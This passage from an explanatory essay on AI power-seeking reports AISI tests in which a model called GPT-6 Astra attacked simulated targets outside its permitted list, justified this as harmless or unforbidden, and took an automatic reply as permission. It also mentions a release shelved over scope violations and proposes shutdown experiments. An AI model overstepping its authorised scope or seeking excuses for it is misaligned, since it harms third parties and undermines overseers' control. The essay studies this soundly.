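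AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets elsewhere in the simulation. Misreading the limit doesn't easily explain those cases, although Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sometimes justified its actions by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

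Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent that asks has at least considered that it might need permission, so accepting such a weak answer is closer to looking for an excuse than to misunderstanding a rule, though the two are hard for an observer to tell apart.

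The test gave Astra a reason to look for other means, since the model had a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico. This resembles the office tasks in which the official procedure couldn't succeed, where models were also far more likely to leave their scope. The result is therefore consistent with a narrow goal pursued by means outside its scope. To rule out a wider goal, AISI would need a matching test in which the attack didn't help with the task. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

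OpenAI's results for the same model are more favourable. *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* states that in the company's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. These findings and AISI's can both be true, because a model may respect limits better in ordinary work and worse when it has a difficult attack to complete. A low average rate of violations is therefore not enough to predict what a scheduler will do when its permitted means fail.

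In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's decision suggests that it considered this a serious problem, but does not show which of the three explanations accounts for it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

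AISI published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models were assigned to attack the network, so success didn't require them to leave their scope. The models' safeguards were off, and no human defenders were present. Still, a port authority has less reason than a year earlier to assume that its scheduler couldn't do much outside the harbour.

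### Why these results do not test the theorems

A rate such as 29.2 per cent is a share of one model's runs, while the theorems concern shares of goals. Nobody knows what goals these models have or how to list the rearranged versions of them, so neither Astra's result nor GPT-5.5's clean record is evidence for or against a theorem that predicts a majority. The theorems are proved, so an experiment could only show whether their assumptions describe a particular kind of agent.

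Most of these experiments change the circumstances and keep the assigned task the same. Testing Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training chooses randomly among compatible goals would require comparing many agents in the same circumstances. Researchers could train many small agents to run the same simulated harbour, with different random starting points, until all of them did it equally well, then put each in the same unfamiliar situation and offer it shutdown. With three suitable recurrent states, the theorem's assumptions imply that at least about three quarters of the agents should stay on. If nearly all of them shut down, or if they all did the same thing for a reason unrelated to the number of recurrent states, that would be evidence that training doesn't choose among compatible goals at random.

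The same agents could help answer the question about scope. Half could train in a simulator where the region never changes, and half in one where they could affect the region but lost reward for doing so. Afterwards, all the agents would get a chance to change something outside the harbour, without penalty and with no effect on the harbour. Agents with a domain-only goal would have no reason to do so. Comparing the two groups would show whether the second kind of training narrows what agents do outside the harbour, at least for agents too simple to recognise the test.
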